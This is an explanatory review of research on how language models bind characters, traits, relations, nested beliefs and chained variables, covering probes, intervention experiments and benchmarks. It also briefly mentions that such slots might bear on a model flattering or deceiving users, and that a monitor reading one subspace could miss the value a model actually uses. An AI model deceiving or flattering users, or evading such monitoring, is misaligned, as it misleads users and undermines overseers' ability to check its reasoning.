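αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀ h)

predicted trait of e = softmax(sum over k of αₑₖ zₖ)

Suppose the text describes Alice and then Bob. At the end of one of Bob's sentences, Bob's router can select the slot for the current character, while Alice's router selects the slot for the previous one. The slots have no preset meanings. The probe learns the classifiers and routers together, and its only training objective is to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

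The table shows how accuracy on held-out texts rose with the number of slots:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |

These averages look low because they include characters from much earlier in the text. Each text requires 144 predictions, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always predicted the current character's trait correctly and was at chance on the rest would score about 27 percent. If it also always predicted the previous character's trait correctly, it would score about 46 percent. The scores for one and two slots are close to these figures, so the second slot seems to add mainly information about the previous character.

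The detailed results for Qwen3-32B with four slots agree. The probe decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the text, whose trait remained decodable much later. Separate probes for every combination of token and character gave a similar pattern, so the design of the multi-slot probe did not create it.

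The current-entity and prior-entity slots use largely separate directions, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. The researchers also measured how similar the traits are to one another within each slot. These similarities had a correlation of 0.34 between the two slots, so the prior-entity representation is not just a rotated copy of the current one.

This separation could help a model avoid giving Alice's trait to Bob, but it also makes activations harder to interpret. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the words where it is most active. If the feature is active in Bob's description because the previous character was calm, they might wrongly label it as being about Bob.

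The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Characters' slots depended on whether they were the current or the previous character rather than on who described them, although an extra slot partly tracked earlier characters described by the same speaker. The pattern hardly changed when the user and the assistant described themselves instead. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that models could use such slots to hold a user's view alongside their own, which might matter for flattery or deception, but the two researchers did not test this.

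### When the model uses the prior-entity copy

Because a decodable trait may play no part in the model's answers, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four intervention experiments with 200 trials each. They used lists of six people, such as:

1. Zed is strong.
2. Alice is tall.
3. Bob is cool.
4. Carol is funny.
5. David is brave.
6. Elaine is organized.

Here the activations in Bob's sentence contain a copy of information about Alice. The experiments tested whether changing that copy affects the answer:

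| Question | Effect of changing the copy in the next person's sentence |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | The answer shifts towards another name |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes more likely |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall person's name? | Almost none |

#### Order

For the question "Who came after Alice?", the researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations in Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the original run. The words stayed the same, but David's sentence now carried the information that the previous person was Alice.

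The model's preference shifted from "Bob" towards "David". Copying only the keys, which attention heads search by, had a larger effect than copying only the values. This supports the idea that the model finds the answer by searching for a sentence marked with "the previous person is Alice". Changing Alice's and Carol's own sentences also had a large effect.

#### Conflicts

In the conflict experiment, the original list contained no opposites. Copying the activations at "cool" from a list where the previous person was uncool would have been a poor test, because they might already contain the conclusion that there is a conflict. The researchers instead estimated a vector for each trait of the previous person, by averaging activations over 1,000 lists. At "cool", they added:

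0.1 × (vector for "previous person is uncool" − vector for "previous person is tall")

Adding the vector made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. The change worked when the researchers made it at the input to the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token on its own, but not when they changed only the keys and values that later tokens read. The model thus seems to compare Bob with the previous person while it processes Bob's sentence, before it reaches the end of the prompt.

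Changing the representation of Alice in her own sentence gave less clear results. Adding the vector and subtracting it both made "yes" more likely, which suggests that the change partly damaged the model's processing.

#### Direct recall

The researchers tested whether the model could use the copy to report that someone is tall. They started with a list in which nobody was tall and replaced some of its activations with those from a list in which Alice was tall. Replacing the activations in Alice's sentence made the model more likely to answer "yes". Replacing those in Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although the new activations contained a decodable trace of Alice's height.

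The experiment on names gave the same result. In the second list, Alice was funny and Carol was tall. When the researchers copied Alice's and Carol's sentences, the model's answer shifted from "Alice" towards "Carol", but copying the sentences after those two did not shift it. Changing the prior-entity information also had no effect when the researchers asked the model to recite the whole list.

The direct recall results are strong evidence about how the model ordinarily recalls information, but weaker evidence about what it could do. When the researchers changed the copy in Bob's sentence, Alice's sentence still contained the original information, and the model may use that by default. Blocking attention to Alice's sentence would test whether the model can use the copy instead.

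A preference for the original sentence would be compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that CodeLlama-13B gathers the facts it needs only when it reaches the question. The model can retrieve each fact from earlier in the text as long as the fact has its own words there. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", however, the two facts share the object word "food".

### How stronger models might succeed

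Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which a model could keep the two facts apart:

- It could compress each person and verb into a single vector. "Food" would then carry one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes".
- It could use separate slots at "food", with "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in the other.
- It could spread the facts over neighbouring tokens, for example by storing Alice's fact at "food" and Bob's at the full stop after it.

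The vectors for whole pairs work like tensor products, so their sums at "food" and "drinks" would differ. Bogdan and Lindsey see some support for this option in Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding IDs, where the vector that links a person to an object depended partly on the verb.

For a question about what Alice prepares, there would be one match for "Alice" and one for "prepares" at each object word, "food" and "drinks". The two matches are in the same slot at "food" but in different slots at "drinks". A head that added up all the matches would score the two words equally, so the model also needs a separate search in each slot or some other way to require both matches in the same slot.

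Spreading the facts over two tokens avoids the problem, because each token then carries only one binding, as in the separated sentences. If a model does this, swapping the activations at the full stops should change some answers, and swapping those at the object words should change others. If it instead uses slots or a vector for each whole pair, the object words alone could supply both facts. Outside researchers would need an open model that passes the test to run this experiment, because they have no access to the activations of Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

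### Possible causes of the failures

The separated condition shows that most of these models can interpret the words and answer questions about four crossed facts, so their difficulty with the original sentences comes from how those sentences present the facts. Bogdan and Lindsey attribute this difficulty to the need to store and retrieve two bindings at the same token, and the better scores on flipped sentences support their explanation.

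The grammar of the sentences is another possible cause. They use right node raising, in which two verbs share an object that appears only after the second verb. In speech, people usually mark this construction with pauses and emphasis. In writing, a model might treat "Alice prepares" as complete and connect "food" only with Bob. It would then fail because it misread the sentence, not because it couldn't bind two facts. Neither control condition uses this construction, so the controls can't distinguish a misreading from a failure to bind.

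A useful control is an uncrossed version, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Carol prepares and Dan consumes drinks." The grammar is the same, but each person goes with only one object. If a model answers incorrectly when asked what Alice prepares here, it has probably parsed the sentence incorrectly. If it answers correctly here but fails on the crossed version, it more likely has trouble matching each person with the right verb.

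The intervention experiments do not identify the cause either. They used lists in which each person had one trait and a separate sentence, and none changed the activations at a shared object word. Qwen3-32B makes limited use of prior-entity information, so it plausibly cannot retrieve a second binding from one token. But both people appear before "food" in the sentence test, so it is unclear whether either fact would be in the prior-entity slot.

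A probe at "food" and the following full stop could narrow down the possible explanations. If it could decode both facts on questions that the model gets wrong, the problem would be in retrieval. If it could decode only one, the model probably never stored the other there. The probe would need testing on combinations of people and verbs that were not in its training data, to check that it had not just memorized the training pairs.

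Even if a probe always identified the correct answer, the layer it reads might not be the right place to correct errors. In their study of nouns paired with action words, Ravulapalli and colleagues also shifted activations towards the correct answer itself, at the layer they had chosen for the probe. This corrected between 18 and 100 percent of errors, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so most of its errors would have remained even with a perfect probe.

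Written reasoning may make the limitation matter less in practice. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model can restate the text as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", the form that most models handle almost perfectly, but they did not test this. While restating the text, the model still has to complete "Alice prepares" with the right object, and it fails at this step when someone else begins the reply. This may be easier when the model works through one sentence at a time, because the first sentence contains only one object.

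## Relations with three to six arguments

To find the right object in Bogdan and Lindsey's crossed sentences, a model has to combine a person and a verb. A relation with more arguments can require it to combine more items at once. For example, "On Monday, Ann sent Bob tea by train" has five arguments. But adding arguments usually makes a text longer and brings in more entities, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes. A good test increases the number of arguments a model has to combine while keeping text length and the number of entities the same.

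### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measure a task's relational complexity by the number of variables a person must represent at once in its hardest step. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each is simple, so its relational complexity is low.

People can make a task less complex by segmentation, which means working through it in smaller steps, or by chunking, which means treating several items as one. Speed, for example, combines distance and time in a single number. The drawback of chunking is that someone who thinks only of "60 km/h" cannot work out how the speed changes if the same journey takes half as long.

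Some relations with three arguments also split into pairs without any loss. Halford and colleagues give this example:

| Person | Game | Place |
|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school |
| John | soccer | park |
| Mark | soccer | park |

Two lists, one of who played what and one of where each game took place, are enough to recover all three facts. If we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, joining the lists also produces "John played soccer at the school", which is false. A third list, of who played where, does not rule this out, because John did play another game at the school. The relation has three arguments in both cases, but with the fourth fact it can no longer be split into pairs.

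Event IDs replace each three-way fact with links to an event, which seems to avoid having to combine three items at once. Halford and colleagues reply that creating the event's symbol already requires combining all three. This objection may be weaker for a language model, which could assign event IDs by sentence order before relating the items in each sentence.

Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can process about four variables at once. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives a limit of two for most 2-year-olds and three for most 5-year-olds. People who reach their limit may fall back on simpler relations. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing a three-factor experiment two factors at a time, which gives most of the results but misses any three-way interaction.

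A task can become more complex without involving more items. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* describes a task in which people check whether three numbers are the same, ascending or all different. Checking for "ascending" takes two comparisons, but checking for "all different" requires comparing all three pairs. Accuracy falls as the rules become more complex.

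### Number puzzles in REL

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines relational complexity as the minimum number of independent items that a solver must bind at once. The benchmark has tasks from algebra, biology and chemistry, and the main results are for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, three leading models of late 2025.

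In the algebra tasks, a model chooses a missing number from eight answers, so random guessing gives 12.5 percent accuracy. One item with a complexity of one has the rows "633, 633, 633", "354, 354, 354" and "761, 761, ?". The rule is that all numbers in a row are equal, so the answer is 761.

An item with a complexity of four uses a stack of three grids. The first two are enough to find the answer:

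| Row | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 5 | 13, 24, 29 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 9 | 17, 25, 31 |
| 3 | 1, 7, 9 | 17, 22, ? |

Each number in the second grid is the sum of four numbers in the first: the three in the same column, and the one to the left of the same position. For instance, 22 is 6 + 8 + 7 + 1. The missing number is therefore 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30. The hard part is finding the rule. A solver who knows it can add the numbers one at a time, so the addition has a complexity below four by Halford and colleagues' definition.

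| Rule | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, or a fixed step between them | 1 or 2 | about 91% on the largest grids |
| The same numbers in every row, in a different order | length of the row | about 12% for Claude and Gemini on the largest grids |
| Sum of four numbers | 4 | 56–64% on small stacks, 77–87% on large ones |
| Sum of five numbers | 5 | 41–50% on small stacks, 53–64% on large ones |
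| Sum of neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | about 12% |

The largest grids are 30 by 30 under both of the first two rules, so input size does not explain that difference. Larger stacks even helped with the sums, probably because they contain more examples of the rule.

The comparison between four and five numbers comes closest to adding a single argument, but the printed examples also differ in their arithmetic. The five-number example follows its rule only if the solver divides each sum by 11 and keeps the remainder. The missing number is 9, because 9 + 7 + 9 + 5 + 1 = 31. The lower accuracy could therefore come from the extra arithmetic or from the extra number.

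### Species and mutations in REL

One of the biology tasks keeps the input at a fixed size. A model receives DNA sequences and a family tree, typically for 50 species, and has to name every member of a group of distantly related species that share a stretch of DNA. Average accuracy fell from 35 percent to 1 percent as the group grew from 4 to 25 species. Group size explained more of the variation in accuracy than prompt length did.

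But an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right species. If a model identified each species independently, 35 percent accuracy for a group of four would mean a 77 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 25 right would then be about 0.1 percent. So accuracy could fall this far even if there were no limit on how many species a model can relate at once. Gemini's typical error fits this explanation, since it often found only part of the group.

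Another biology task tests interactions that do not reduce to pairs. The model sees how well a protein works with every combination of a few mutations, and has to choose the best description of how they interact. For three mutations, the following quantity measures the three-way interaction, where f₁₁₀ is the score with only the first two mutations present:

f₁₁₁ − f₁₁₀ − f₁₀₁ − f₀₁₁ + f₁₀₀ + f₀₁₀ + f₀₀₁ − f₀₀₀

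This is zero if the effects of single mutations and pairs account for all the scores. On a fluorescent protein, GPT-5.2 was right 81 percent of the time with two mutations, 28 percent with three, 46 percent with four, 13 percent with five and 12 percent with six. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time with two mutations and 25 percent with more. Accuracy did not fall steadily, and the table doubles in length with each added mutation, from 4 rows to 64, so the longer tables may be a cause of the lower accuracy.

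The chemistry results show that factors other than complexity can greatly affect scores. Two tasks both have a complexity of two, but models scored 65.7 percent at checking whether molecules share a formula and 38.1 percent at finding the largest structure the molecules have in common.

Raising the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens typically added only two or three percentage points in the algebra tasks. In the species task, step-by-step instructions raised accuracy from 45 to 65 percent for groups of four but left it at 5 percent for groups of 25.

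REL is good evidence that these models did badly on many problems that involve many items. It is weaker evidence about binding in text, because the models also had to discover rules, do arithmetic or search long sequences. A more direct test could use eight sentences such as "On Monday, Ann sent Bob tea", with the drinks assigned in three different ways:

| Delivery | Sender decides | Sender and recipient decide | Sender, recipient and day decide |
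|---|---|---|---|
| Ann to Bob, Monday | tea | tea | tea |
| Ann to Bob, Friday | tea | tea | milk |
| Ann to Dan, Monday | tea | milk | milk |
| Ann to Dan, Friday | tea | milk | tea |
| Carla to Bob, Monday | milk | milk | milk |
| Carla to Bob, Friday | milk | milk | tea |
| Carla to Dan, Monday | milk | tea | tea |
| Carla to Dan, Friday | milk | tea | milk |

All three texts have the same length, the same people and four deliveries of each drink. The question can also stay the same, for example "What did Bob get from Ann on Monday?" The texts differ only in how many items the model has to combine.

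### Looking for arity in activations

Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, looked for a sign of the number of arguments inside three Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The main results come from 400 artificial prompts per model, each containing several relations with three, four, five or six arguments. Kobrosly compared three ways of choosing a group of words from a prompt:

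- True groups contain the arguments of one relation, in order.
- Scrambled groups keep the roles but take the arguments from different relations in the same prompt.
- Random groups contain unrelated words.

The comparison uses the orientation of the words' activation vectors. In a plane, the turn from one vector to another is either clockwise or anticlockwise. Three vectors in space are either right-handed or left-handed. For any number of vectors, the sign of a determinant gives the orientation, and swapping two vectors reverses it. Kobrosly first reduced the activations to as many dimensions as there were words in the group, which the determinant requires.

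If true groups usually have the same orientation, their signs are predictable. Entropy measures how unpredictable they are, from 0 when all signs agree to 1 when they split evenly:

H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

D = H(scrambled groups) − H(true groups)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative signs. If 18 of 20 true groups had the same orientation and the scrambled groups split evenly, D would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Random groups serve as a common baseline and cancel out of D. Kobrosly found these values:

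| Arguments | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

D was also larger for complete sets of arguments than for their subsets. These values come from the best layer for each row, but they remained positive when Kobrosly chose the layer on half the prompts and measured D on the other half. With more varied wording, D ranged from 0.15 to 0.55, and the difference between complete sets and subsets disappeared in one case and almost disappeared in another.

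The result may depend only on word order and not on the relations. The words in a true group come from one clause and follow each other in the text. A scrambled group takes words from different clauses, so its first argument may come after its second. Activations carry information about order, and changing the order of vectors can reverse their orientation. Kobrosly reports no control for word position. One such control would run the same test on unrelated words in lists of the same shape. If these also had consistent orientations, the statistic would be measuring order and not the relation.

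### Whether the models use the orientation

Kobrosly also changed activations, but on a different task with only two roles. Each prompt describes a grid of eight rows and eight columns, where YES or NO indicates whether a row goes with a column. In the original grid, every row goes with its own column. In the altered grid, several rows share a column, so a different description is correct. Kobrosly took activations for the YES and NO markers from the original prompt at layer 5 and inserted them into the altered one. The table shows how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer, where 1 is a full recovery:

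| Change to the markers' activations | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Original arrangement around the altered average | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Original average only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random noise of the same size | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Kobrosly concludes that the arrangement of the activations matters, not their average. But at such an early layer, replacing a marker's activation may do little more than replace the word "NO" with "YES". The average would also hardly change if both grids have one YES per row.

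The orientation statistic also changed with little change in the answer. In the 405B model, assigning the original activations to the wrong markers restored 66 percent of the difference in orientation between the two grids, but only 9 percent of the difference in the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the activations at the markers, but it does not show that the model uses their orientation. It also does not test relations with three to six arguments. The 8B model, which had the strongest orientation signal for those relations, chose the right description of the grid only 25 percent of the time.

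### Three-way relationships in diagrams

A model that cannot represent a three-way relation might reduce it to a pair. *ERUnderstand* (Ansari, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors by vision-language models converting images of database diagrams into structured text. These diagrams usually show entities as boxes and relationships as diamonds, with lines between them.

In one example, a diamond called "schedules" connects the boxes Vet, Pet and Visit. Qwen-3 found the relationship but listed only Vet and Visit, so its output shows that vets schedule visits but not which pet a visit is for.

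The table shows average F1 scores, which penalize both missing and invented elements and have a maximum of 1. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. The collected diagrams come from textbooks and the web, and the researchers generated the synthetic ones.

| Element | Collected, non-reasoning | Collected, reasoning | Synthetic, non-reasoning | Synthetic, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
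| Entities | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All relationships | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Relationships between three or more entities | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Attributes with several values | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Even the reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-pro and Gemini 3 Pro, did poorly on relationships between three or more entities. But the models may have failed to see the third line rather than failed to represent a third role. They read 95.5 percent of the labels correctly, so poor text recognition was not the main problem, though they may still have had trouble following the lines.

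Several results suggest that they often cannot. The models tended to invent relationships between boxes that were close together and to miss those between distant boxes. For the non-reasoning models, attributes with several values were almost as hard as three-way relationships, although these attributes involve no extra entity and many of the diagrams mark them with a double outline. Replacing meaningful names with random letters also lowered scores, so the models had been guessing some of the structure from the names. The output format may also have contributed, because the example relationship in the printed template has only two entities.

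Ansari and colleagues did not test the models on the same relationships described in words. If a model is given the sentence "A vet schedules a visit for a pet" and still leaves the pet out of its structured output, the error does not come from the image. Researchers could also ask the model which boxes touch the "schedules" diamond. If it names all three but lists only two in the relationship, it has read the diagram correctly and lost the third entity afterwards.

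## Nested structures: beliefs about beliefs and chained variables

In "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue", the statement about the cup fills a role in the statement about Ben, which fills a role in the statement about Anna. Code has similar structures. After the lines a = 5 and b = a, b has the value 5, but the second line links b only to a, so a model also has to look up the value of a.

A flat list of bindings cannot represent these levels. Suppose a text says that Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue, and that Ben thinks Anna thinks it is red. Anna, Ben and the cup all occur with both colours, so links between pairs of words cannot separate the two statements. Giving each statement an ID is not enough, because Anna and Ben would each have both IDs. The model also has to record who is the outer thinker and who is the inner one, and each further level needs another such label. In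 the code example, a flat list would give b a name instead of a value.

Most experiments on belief inside models involve a single level, where one character's belief differs from reality.

### Where models separate belief from reality

Steele and colleagues used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They found two subspaces, which they call the value slot and the router. The value slot, at the colour word, holds the colour. The router, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports the belief or the fact.

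They located both with distributed alignment search, which learns what to swap:

1. Run the model on two texts with different answers, such as "blue" and "red".
2. Pick a few directions, the columns of a matrix R, and copy only that part of the activation from the second text into the first.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent until the swap makes the model give the second text's answer as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
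4. Test R on texts that the search did not use.

Such a search can find directions that change the answer even though the model does not normally rely on them. Steele and colleagues therefore also tested each subspace on a kind of question it was not trained for. A transfer score of 1 means the subspace controls answers to the new kind of question just as well as answers to the kind it was trained for, and 0 means it does no better than a random subspace.

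A text can state Anna's belief or leave the model to infer it from what she saw. In base models, which are not yet trained to follow instructions, a subspace trained on one kind of belief scored 0.74 to 0.97 on the other. Inferring a belief still takes an extra step. In the stories about two painters, the inferred belief almost always followed the painter the character saw. When the story stated the belief, adding a clause about who saw what almost never changed it.

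Transfer between belief and reality was 89 to 95 percent in Qwen and Mistral models, and averaged 87 percent in OLMo-2, so the value slot does not distinguish belief from reality. This would be expected if the subspace simply encodes the colour, since it would then affect every question about that colour. The slot may be close to what Feng and Steinhardt treat as a word's content. A probe could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from the belief or the reality clause, so that information is present at the word, but not in the slot.

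The router is the more informative finding. To isolate it, the researchers took the donor activation from a text about a different object in a different colour. The model never named the donor's colour after the swap, so the swap did not copy a colour. Instead, the model reported the belief in its own text when the donor was about a belief, and the fact when the donor was about reality. The belief and reality routers were nearly at right angles, and using the wrong one produced at most 28 percent of the effect.

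Removing the router from an ordinary run also sharply reduced accuracy. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96 percent to zero on belief questions and from 100 to 2 percent on reality questions, while removing a random subspace changed almost nothing. In one control, applying the belief router to a question that was already about a belief should have had no effect, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers.

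### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tested other contexts in which an object can differ from how it is in reality, such as paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and argued that language builds them all in the same way, whereas formal semantics treats them separately.

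The researchers trained a router on one kind of context and applied it to the others. They had decided beforehand that a transfer score of 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. Three models with about three billion parameters each scored 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89. A router trained on contexts about the past also worked on those about the future, switching 81 to 90 percent of answers, compared with about 30 percent for a random subspace.

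Belief and reality have separate routers, but a belief and a painting share one. This may be because the texts gave each object only one alternative to its real colour, so a signal meaning "not the real one" would be enough. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two unreal contexts have separate routers when each gives the same object a different colour.

They also found that the colour a model reports can differ from the one it reasons with. A rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one subspace always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. Swapping a second subspace always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour in 32 percent of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B. A monitor that reads only the first subspace could miss the value the model uses in its next step.

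### Outdated photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism behind false beliefs is specific to minds. Besides their story about the food truck, they used photographs and Python code, which raise the same question of whether an old value survives a change:

| Task | The old value survives | The new value replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move |
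| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it afterwards |
| Code | b = a.copy(), then an item in a changes | b = a, then an item in a changes |

In Python, if `a` is a list, `b = a` gives that list a second name, so a later change to the list also shows up under `b`. A copy made before the change would not show it.

The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The heads that affected whether the model used the old or the current value, which the researchers call divergence heads, were mainly in layers 29 to 35. The heads that retrieved the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects. The pattern of divergence effects across all 1,920 heads was similar in the three tasks, with correlations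 between 0.76 and 0.87.

To test whether the heads carry the same signal in each task, the researchers steered 22 divergence heads along directions they had estimated from beliefs, photographs or code. The table shows the shift in the model's preference between the two answers, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction:

| Test questions | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
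|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions derived from the photograph and code tasks worked well on belief questions, producing 75 to 111 percent of the effect of directions derived from belief questions themselves. Transfer into photographs and code was weaker, so the three tasks seem to share only part of a signal. A shift in preference does not always change the answer. In a separate experiment that edited the residual stream, adding the false-belief signal switched 31 percent of true-belief answers to the old location, while subtracting it switched only 5 percent of false-belief answers to the current location.

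*Mechanist* (2026) reports more specialized heads in Pythia models and OLMo, with one group for beliefs the text attributes to someone and another for personal beliefs. Both results could be right, because heads that help with another person's belief might also help with an outdated photograph.

In both the slot-and-router account and the divergence account, the model chooses the value late in the prompt and uses machinery that is not exclusive to beliefs. But Steele and colleagues keep the text the same and change whether the question asks about Anna or reality, while Sahin and colleagues always ask about Alice and change whether she missed the move. The router could therefore select whose view the question is about, and the divergence signal could determine whether that view contains the old or the current value. Lookbacks might then fetch the value, as Sahin and colleagues suggest.

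The two accounts still differ in one way, because Sahin and colleagues can steer answers both ways by adding or subtracting one direction, while Steele and colleagues find two nearly perpendicular routers. A story with three locations would test the accounts further. If Alice saw the truck only at the first location, Bob saw it move to the second, and nobody saw it move to the third, the distinction between old and current locations would not be enough to identify where Bob believes the truck is.

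### One belief inside another

Steele and colleagues report their work on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's belief, as preliminary. One text reads "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red." The model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Base models of every size up to 32 billion parameters usually named the real colour:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy |
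|---|---|
| Base | 9% |
| Base, with worked examples | 11% |
| Base, with a prompt that sets out the two steps | at least 99% |
| Instruction-tuned | 94% |

The base model could evidently combine the two steps but did not do so unprompted. Performance also varied with the type of story, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88 percent on these texts but 57 to 65 percent on stories where someone moves an object while another character is away.

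The colour text does not strictly require nesting, because "What does Ben think?" has the same answer as the question about Anna. To test the router, the researchers used a story about deception in which the two questions have different answers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the router for the second-order belief had no effect on first-order questions, and the router for the first-order belief had no effect on second-order questions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two kinds of belief shared a value slot, with transfer scores of 0.90 and 1.00. Each result comes from one model.

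The companion paper found the same pattern in other combinations. Random subspaces scored 0.03 or less on the slot test:

| Nested context | Transfer, value slot | Transfer, router |
|---|---|---|
| A past belief ("used to believe") | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| A photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.02 or less |
| A painting inside a belief | 0.97 | 0.02 or less |

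Steele and colleagues conclude that a model reuses the slot and makes a new router for the nested context. They cannot tell whether the new router combines a part for "past" with a part for "belief", because their search finds only what distinguishes a context from its simpler version. If every combination needs its own router, the number of routers grows as quickly as the number of combination IDs would. If models build routers from parts, a few parts could serve many depths of nesting, but the model would still have to track their order to distinguish a painting of a photograph from a photograph of a painting.

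Possibility was an exception. When a text said that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, models often gave "red" for both the actual and the possible belief.

### How many levels a question really tests

A question can name four people and still test only one level of belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move together, that one event is enough to answer the question.

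A question about nested beliefs can be broken into shorter ones, such as what Amy thinks and what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Each of these is settled by the latest event that bears on it, and the number of distinct events is the question's effective order. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone move the cake to the cupboard, and Amy later sees it moved to the fridge while Ben is away. Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, so the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is has an effective order of two. In the Hi-ToM benchmark, only 2.5 percent of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four.

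You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on its own event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without requesting extended reasoning, and gave a few of the stories to 20 people, who could not reread them:

| Levels | Models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 6.7% |
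| 5 | 21.9% | 11.7% |

With reasoning, the models averaged about 60 percent at four levels and 58 percent at five. On the prose versions of the stories, Opus 5.5 scored 34 percent with open answers and 92 percent when choosing from seven options, even though the wrong options could include the answers to shallower questions. Its low open-answer score is therefore weak evidence that it cannot represent nested beliefs. The other three models' scores differed by no more than ten points between the two formats.

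Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shallower question. At four levels, these made up 75 percent of the errors by Gemma 4 31B and 50 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. You et al. blocked attention to one paragraph at a time to see which ones the models used. For correct answers, the paragraph that settled the full question mattered far more than those that settled shallower ones. When a model answered a shallower question instead, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most. The models seem to search for one deciding event and sometimes choose the one for the wrong chain of people.

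You and colleagues also had models turn each story into records of who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. A short program then answered the questions from these records. This raised average accuracy at four levels to 70 percent without extended reasoning. When the records held only a flat list of the people involved, without who knew about whom, accuracy over all questions fell by 23.5 points.

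### Learning to follow chained variables

Code makes the depth of a chain easier to control. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs. Each program has 16 assignments and ends with a query for the value of one variable. In the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, finding the value of z takes three steps. The programs have chains of one to four steps, plus distractor chains that lead elsewhere or branch off from the correct one.

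The model learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | Name a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Name the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Follow the chain |

The second strategy works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start early in the program. The finished model still used it. Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and traced the change through the activations. When the digit was on line 1, the change mostly went straight to the end of the prompt in the first layers. Otherwise the change moved along the chain, from "8" to the "b" in q = b and then to the "q" in z = q, mainly in layers 6 to 9. One attention head handled both the second and the third step, so the model does not need a separate head for each depth. But in four-step chains, the trace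 disappeared partway.

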